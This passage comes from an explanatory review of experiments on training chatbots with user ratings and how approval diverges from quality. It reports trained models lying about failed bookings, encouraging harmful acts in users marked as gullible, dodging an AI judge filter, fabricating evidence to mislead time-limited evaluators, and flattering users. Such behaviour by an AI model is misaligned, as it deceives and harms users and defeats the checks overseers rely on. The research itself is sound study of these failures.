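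The main weakness of the original experiment is that its gold score also comes from a model. The gold model replaces the human raters, so the experiment measures only the reward model's mistakes about what people like ($R - H$) and not people's mistakes about what serves them ($H - V$). If human raters would have rated flattery highly, the gold model may well do so too, and the flattery would show up as quality in the results. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out this source of error, and that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make a synthetic experiment a poor guide to the real world. If the gold and proxy models share biases that people do not, the true divergence is probably larger than the measured one.

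This weakness affects the usual remedy, which is to collect fresh ratings and train a new reward model from time to time. Suppose a company does this $k$ times on the way to distance $d$. Each stage covers $d/k$, so if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same the total gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from starting afresh. Gao and colleagues offered this estimate without testing it. Even if it is right, fresh ratings reduce only $R - H$.

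### Legal answers with no answer in them

Experiments that use questions with known answers don't need a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They also recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a reply with no answer in the required form.

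Over about 15,000 scored replies, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Someone who saw only the proxy would have concluded that the model was learning law.

The true reward stayed roughly flat even though the trained model had stopped giving usable answers to most questions. On 320 test questions, the original model got 50 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average true reward of 0.10. The trained model got 7 per cent right and 4 per cent wrong and gave no usable answer to the other 89 per cent, for an average of 0.03. Guessing and giving no answer earn nearly the same true reward, so the collapse is obvious only from the share of questions answered, which Sahoo and Shenk also recorded.

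The cause may be a simple length limit. The researchers limited replies to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. The proxy score kept rising with length beyond that limit, so replies grew from 136 tokens early in training to around 250, and many probably ended before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a rerun with a higher limit would show. The trained model was right on 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, but that is too few questions to show that it kept its legal ability.

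The researchers had also designed a warning score for replies that merely look lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, so training pushed it close to its maximum for nearly every reply, and it no longer distinguished good replies from bad. Although the score was held out from training, it was not independent of the proxy.

This was one training run on one model, with a proxy that few companies would use on its own. It is a clear case of a score rising without any improvement in quality, but it involved no human ratings, so it gives little evidence of how often a thumbs-up rate would do the same.

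### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a setup much closer to that of the imaginary company that trains on clicks. They trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings where they expected trouble.

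| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels an urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking software returns an error that the user cannot see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
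| Political questions | The question reveals the user's political views | To agree strongly, however extreme they are |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations, so the chatbot never received the same one twice. To simulate the ratings, the researchers told a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to take the user's point of view and score each reply from 1 to 10. (They used GPT-4o-mini for action advice, where Llama was not realistic enough.) They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gave each one, so an even chance of 8 or 9 counted as 8.5. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers used scores because models that were asked for an occasional thumbs-up followed the instruction badly.

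The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single replies labelled good or bad rather than from compared pairs, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each round of training, the updated chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers used the ratings of those conversations to train the next version. A company that retrains every month on the latest clicks does much the same. The researchers stopped when the ratings no longer rose and examined the version with the highest ratings, reasoning that a developer would choose that one.

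Every round brought fresh ratings of the latest replies, so they had no old reward model to go out of date. The error $H - V$, which Gao and colleagues had left out, could still occur. For the second score, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, except in action advice, where the simulation recorded whether the user went ahead with the harmful act.

The original model had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some cases of action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Nobody showed it examples of harmful replies, so it could find them only through random variation, when a slightly more indulgent reply got a better rating. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as the ratings rose. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicines from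 work and selling them to fund her gambling. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her on keeping the stock records straight.

Booking assistance is perhaps the most instructive case, because users don't have to be gullible to be misled. The booking software always failed, and users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it said so, so it learned not to tell them. Often it told the user that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, or requested more details without mentioning the failure. Most people would be pleased with a chatbot that said it had booked their flight, and they would sincerely give it a thumbs-up before finding out that they had no booking.

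Action advice is the least realistic setting. Williams and colleagues gave simulated users a good experience if they took the harmful step, so the chatbot could get higher ratings later by persuading them to take it. This has some basis in reality, since some people enjoy their first cigarette, but the researchers accept that the set-up is artificial.

### Two per cent of users

Not everyone in a therapy conversation would reward encouragement. Many people who ask for help with gambling would be angry to hear that they should gamble more. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated this experiment with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users would give good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a short note about each user, like those a memory feature keeps. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot,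 and the others as independent people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. This earns the most reward because each group gets the replies it rates highly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable group shrank, and the researchers did not find a share small enough to prevent it.

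In a related run with 10 per cent gameable users, the chatbot responded very differently to two versions of a user that differed only in the notes about him. In both, a restaurant owner said that he had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. When the notes about him included overdependence on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot told him to take a small dose. When they instead included openness to other ways of managing stress, it congratulated him on the three days and offered to help him get through the week without the drug.

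To test whether describing a user as gullible had encouraged the chatbot to take advantage, the researchers replaced the character descriptions with hints about favourite colours. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour even faster. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful, and so less likely to happen upon replies that were rewarded. However, the colour test used equal numbers of the two groups, so it does not show that such a faint hint would be enough when only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

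They also gave both groups the same openings, so the chatbot had to work out each user's type during the conversation, and it made many mistakes. About 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20 per cent of its conversations with other users. A chatbot needs a reliable cue to target users precisely, and without one it also harms some users who never rewarded harmful behaviour.

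A company that watches averages would find the harm in the 2 per cent run harder to notice than in a run where everybody gets bad advice. In the previous section's three-reply example, a rare reply also barely affected the average until selection made it common, but here the harmful replies stay rare. Even if every conversation with a gameable user went wrong, 98 per cent of all conversations could still be fine, and an overall quality score would hardly move.

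### Tests and safeguards that missed the harm

Developers do not rely on ratings alone, so Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests. Two measured sycophancy, one by checking whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested another, and the other by checking whether it gave more favourable feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. A third measured how toxic the model's completions of unfinished sentences were.

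Scores on these tests often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model with 2 per cent gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. Yet the harm spread beyond the training conversations. A model trained only on action advice also lied consistently about failed bookings, which it had never practised. The tests most likely missed this because their quiz questions include no hidden error messages and no users who want permission to gamble.

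Adding safety data to the training made the public test results more misleading. The researchers mixed in two public collections of human judgements about helpful and safe replies, making up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But the models did better on the public tests, so a developer who checked only those tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

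Filtering was more successful, but only in some settings. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini removed any conversations it classified as harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

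In booking assistance, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, still without telling them about the error. The judge let many of these conversations through, although Williams and colleagues had given it every advantage they could think of. It could read the error messages that the user could not, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

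Once the judge decides which conversations the chatbot learns from, its verdict is part of the target. The chatbot does best with replies that please the user and pass the judge, and a gentle suggestion to stay at home does both. The judge's approval of the trained chatbot is then weaker evidence of quality than it would have been before, for the same reason that the users' approval is. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still regularly produced harmful replies, even though little more than borderline cases remained in its training data.

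Reading the model's reasoning was not a dependable check either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to write down its motives before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Some of these notes openly discussed manipulating the user, but explicitly harmful motives were rare, so someone checking only for those would have missed most cases. Williams and colleagues also do not treat the notes as a faithful record of how the model reached its replies.

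### How much simulated users can show

The researchers' instructions determined what the users in these experiments liked, so the results cannot show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to gamble, or how many ordinary conversations would turn harmful if a company trained a chatbot on real clicks. A booking tool that fails every time also rewards lying far more than one that fails once in a hundred attempts.

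Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. They do not claim that their simulated ratings are typical, but they think at least some users would rate this way, because people like to have their opinions confirmed, judge replies before the consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. They argue that, given the 2 per cent result, a small minority of such users is enough for the behaviour to emerge. They say they did not use real people because repeatedly releasing and retraining the chatbot would have been very costly, and exposing people to it could have been unethical.

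This is a reasonable defence of a claim about what is possible. But the 2 per cent result requires that the few users with bad judgement favour harmful replies fairly consistently in their ratings, and that something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users. Real users in this minority might reward encouragement and regret it a few days later, and their later ratings could undo some of the damage. The simulation could not capture this because it allowed at most two turns of conversation in each setting.

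Better simulators may narrow the gap between simulated and real users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on logs of real conversations. They found them more realistic than models that were only instructed to act as users, the kind Williams and colleagues used. The same simulators also supplied useful rewards for training chatbots, so simulated approval is a training method as well as a laboratory substitute for real users' approval.

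Some evidence suggests that gains with simulated audiences carry over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. People then compared product descriptions written by one of the models before and after training, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). This check covered only the proxy, audience preference, in one of the three tasks, but it suggests that the simulated customers liked some of the same things as real ones.

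El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for problems such as false product claims and disinformation, and average rates rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. Some of the large percentage increases started from low rates. Disinformation rose by 189 per cent in one model's social media posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, and fell in the other's. In the sales model that people tested, misleading descriptions rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, far too little to account for most of its advantage. That model probably became better at selling in largely honest ways and also slightly less truthful, and counting sales would not distinguish the two changes.

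In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with simulated users whose emotional reaction was the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users while keeping the rest of the training the same. For the second score, they used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Forum members had found half of the posters at fault, so this score rests on human verdicts. Language models still had to decide whether each reply took the poster's side, but their labels matched those of two human annotators in at least 96 per cent of the cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

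The original model sided with 34 per cent of the posters who were at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left this figure roughly unchanged. Each increase of 10 percentage points in these users' share of the training population raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model became more likely to side with all posters, including those who had done nothing wrong, but it did not get worse at telling the two groups apart.

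This differs from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, apparently because the chatbot could not tell who wanted validation. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model did target users by goal. It sided with at least 96 per cent of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. When goals stayed hidden, even a direct request for honesty made little difference. Endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 11 points if they asked to be told when they were wrong, and by 13 points if they made no request.

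Public tests again failed to detect the change. On a standard set of sycophancy tests, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, although their endorsement of posters at fault had risen by 6 to 25 points. Zhang and colleagues also examined six usable models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. Five of them sided with posters at fault more than their original versions did, even when the posters asked for honesty. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the released models differed from their originals in several ways and only one of the two models in which the researchers had predicted the effect clearly showed it.

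Most of these experiments use a language model to judge the replies, and such judges make mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without a user's comments. When a revision fixed a problem only because of the user's comment, the judges often chose the worse answer. A judge can therefore miss real improvement as well as real harm, so some of the apparent gap between ratings and quality in an experiment with such a judge could be the judge's error. This is less of a concern when a chatbot confirms a booking that failed, because the error message shows that the confirmation is false.

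The evidence also comes from small models. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased in all three, with less tuning of the training than for Llama. The later experiments by El and Zou and by Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a repetition on a model as large as those that leading companies now offer. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, and a more capable model might also be quicker to identify which users it can manipulate. It might equally start with safety training that random variation in its replies is less likely to get past.

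## Experiments on whether people's ratings detect bad answers

A person may approve of a bad reply because they lack the knowledge or time to check it, or because they like something else about it, such as that it takes their side in a quarrel. Simulated users cannot show how large these errors are, so several teams have asked real people to judge replies and compared their judgements with a separate measure.

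### Wrong answers under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two open models with 7 billion parameters each, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

One task was reading comprehension. The chatbot had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the chatbot's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. The other task was programming. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and they could run the program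 on their own test cases.

Both tasks have a separate measure of quality. The answer key for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements. A chatbot user deciding whether to click thumbs-up has no such incentive and probably spends less than three minutes on the decision.

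For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

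| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed, so in the earlier notation almost the whole rise was $\Delta E$. The last row shows the false-positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training. A change in which questions it failed therefore cannot explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, the rate was above 50%, so the evaluators did worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

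The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71 per cent of evaluators in the first case, 76 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third.

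The untrained reading model also invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented better evidence. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, it supplied a made-up passage full of figures, and an evaluator agreed with its wrong answer because of the statistics. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the code often passed. One of its programs passed only 27 per cent of the official tests but all of the evaluator's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

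### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that. They accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had co-written the study of simulated thumbs-up described above. But they found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to under 500 tokens before giving it to the chatbot. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

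A chatbot in this position cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can only raise its score by sounding more persuasive. When the critics ran the original code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer base model and instructions to reason step by step. The reward rose as before, but accuracy rose too, from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the failure to learn, but perhaps not everything in the original result.

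*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many developers also cut long inputs, and that it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Real raters often lack that time, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction, and a developer who could supply the full text would normally do so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes chatbots misleading.

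The study is better evidence about the raters. The bugs may explain why the trained chatbot produced persuasive wrong answers, but people still accepted around two-thirds of those answers. They had the passage in front of them and a reason to get it right. The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many of the corrected chatbot's remaining errors evaluators would have caught. They also ran no new training on the programming task. About 30 per cent of that task's problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

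### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually know the facts better than the chatbot does and have no time limit for judging its answer, but judging is difficult because the case is their own. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined how often chatbots side with such users and what the users think of those answers.

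The researchers tested 11 models: four commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They gave each model 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. In every case, readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average. They also endorsed 47 per cent of statements about plainly questionable acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

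One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then compared a chatbot that affirmed the user with one that did not. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, where readers had found the person at fault, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random. The table gives the effect of the affirming chatbot in points on scales from 1 to 7, with 95 per cent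 confidence intervals for the live conversations.

| Participants' answer | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
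| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In the live conversations, the affirming chatbot left people about 25 per cent more convinced they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had talked to the non-affirming chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had talked to the affirming one.

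Suppose a company had run the live conversations as an A/B test and recorded only the measures in the first four rows. The affirming version would have scored higher on quality, both kinds of trust and intention to return, and the company would have released it without seeing the last two rows, which Cheng and colleagues treat as signs of harm. The experiment shows that the ratings contain an error that training could exploit, but it does not show gaming in progress, because nobody trained a chatbot on these ratings.

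The second experiment found another error in people's ratings. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Participants who thought a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted its integrity 1.09 points more. But the label made no significant difference to how far the affirming reply swayed them, so people who trusted the source less were still open to its influence.

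Participants also failed to notice the flattery, and often called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University (2026), in a news article on the research, suggests this is because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. In one example, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution".

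### Whether the affirmation was wrong

Reddit votes may not show who was right in a quarrel, because voters hear only one side and may have stricter or stranger standards than the people involved. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts the causal findings but raises questions about method and interpretation. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use a chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. They had also compared the models with judgements from paid crowdworkers and reached similar results.

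The figure of 51 per cent also needs care because the researchers selected only posts where the vote had gone against the poster. This is why humans appear to have endorsed none of the 2,000 posters. Individual readers no doubt disagreed with some of these verdicts, so the typical person would not score zero.

For the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, and being less willing to apologise is harmful only if an apology was due. If most participants had been blameless, the affirming chatbot would have been more accurate than the other and would have deserved its better ratings. The ratings alone cannot rule this out. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence because a crowd of outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants still rated affirming responses higher.

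The non-affirming chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. There was no neutral version for comparison, because the researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings could therefore come from a dislike of criticism as well as a liking for praise. A company choosing between the two versions would make the same mistake either way, but the explanation affects which chatbot counts as harmful. Perhaps the critical chatbot made people unusually apologetic, and the affirming one left them much as they were.

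### Three weeks of advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and they followed people for longer than one conversation. Cheng and Lee are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent team. To make the chatbot neutral, they used a second call to the model to remove any affirming language from the first call's output.

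In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise. Ratings of the affirming chatbot did not drop towards those of the others, as they should have if people tire of flattery. Participants consistently found it more helpful than the neutral one and were more inclined to act on its advice, and they felt more understood with each session. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

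By the end, users of the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The effect was small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They found no difference in time spent with others or in intellectual humility. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after a single conversation with the affirming chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that some of the harm they measured depends on the comparison with a critical chatbot.

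When the affirming chatbot was compared with the neutral one, the evidence that users rated it higher was stronger than the evidence that it harmed them. Users may therefore be right to value support. Someone who has had a bad day may want to feel understood, and a chatbot that makes them feel that way has helped them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the affirming chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

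So people can distinguish comfort from good advice when they rate each separately. A thumbs-up button collects only one rating, and users may click it for either reason. The clicks are a reasonable measure of success for a company that wants to offer comfort, but they cannot show that the advice improved.

### When more flattery earns nothing

More flattery does not always raise ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave an ordinary version no special instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60, the mildly sycophantic version with 45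 and the strongly sycophantic version with 9.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On 5-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two flattering versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on these measures or on respect. A developer who strengthened the flattery would thus have seen no detectable change in the ratings, even though the strong version abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure.

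The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest reward or penalty. Participants also did not see the wrong answers, which came from a separate test. They discussed opinions, where there was often no wrong answer to give. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed or because of how it expressed its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so flattery did no measurable damage there.

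The result fits with that of Ibrahim and colleagues if approval levels off as a chatbot becomes more agreeable. The ordinary model in this experiment already agreed with users' stated opinions in 72 to 80 per cent of test questions, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Ratings seem to improve when a neutral chatbot becomes agreeable, but may not improve further when it becomes fawning. The two teams used different models and topics, so this is only a plausible reading.

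Some people object once they notice a chatbot's sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who decided that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position, and others who valued the support. Naveed and Fain also cite earlier studies in which more agreement did not increase trust. The effect of agreement on trust seems to depend on the task and on how the chatbot expresses agreement.

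The preference data that developers train on are similarly mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public collections of human choices between replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and raters often favoured validation most strongly where the user deserved it. A reward model trained on such data could learn to agree with users who are right, but it might still learn to flatter users on topics where raters wanted agreement whether or not the user was right.

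## Live tests of emoji reactions and engagement

Participants in an experiment judge replies because researchers ask them to, but users of a live product rarely do. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart emoji, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of using these hearts first to predict how users would receive a new version of the chatbot, and then as a reward for training one. The same metric therefore served both as a check on new versions and as a training target.

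### Learning to predict hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their relation to retention, meaning that a new user was still active between 8 and 14 days after starting. Users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The figure for thumbs-up was 5 per cent, while thumbs-down was associated with lower odds. The researchers adjusted for differences such as how many prompts people sent on the first day. They call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to measure satisfaction directly. Someone who likes chatbots may both give hearts and come back, so the correlation does not show that a chatbot that draws more hearts from the same person will keep that person longer.

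The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Because hearts were so rare, they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent. The model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that had not about 85 per cent of the time.

A more demanding test used ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly to get heart reactions. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared its average P[Love] score with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even at 0.80 the score would be a useful predictor.

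Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use P[Love] as a release gate, holding back any version that would earn fewer hearts. They recommended combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because P[Love] alone would mostly favour a positive tone. Its scores were also a poor guide to whether an answer was true, and they were sometimes low for justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

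### Three versions on live users

Next, the researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a reward for helpfulness, based on the preferences of expert annotators, and a reward for safety. They differed only in the weight on P[Love], which was zero for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

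| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that these percentages are based on small counts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version about 1,100 and the aggressive version about 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 0.7 to 19 per cent for the moderate version and 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the moderate version's gain could be luck. The aggressive version's gain is almost certainly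 not due to luck.

The researchers put the loss of helpfulness at 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, annotators should prefer the better of two replies about 56 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 0.25 points, and about 52 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.07. The average loss was therefore small for the moderate version and noticeable for the aggressive one.

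The researchers also read conversations from all three versions. Optimisation had made the tone more cheerful and added exclamation marks, but had hardly changed the length of replies. The aggressive version also ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. In another example, a reply with a high P[Love] score answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

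The farewells came from a pattern in the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average reply, and P[Love] had learned this correctly. This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because people were probably thanking the chatbot for the conversation they had just had, and cutting the next conversation short does not give them a reason to send a heart.

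But the farewells account for little of the rise in hearts. If a reply with "bye" still earned twice the average, raising the share of such replies from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase hearts by only about 2 per cent, whereas the aggressive version gained 28 per cent. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth may be what someone needs after a break-up, so part of the gain may reflect better replies, though the number of hearts does not show how much.

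### Two links, only one of them tested

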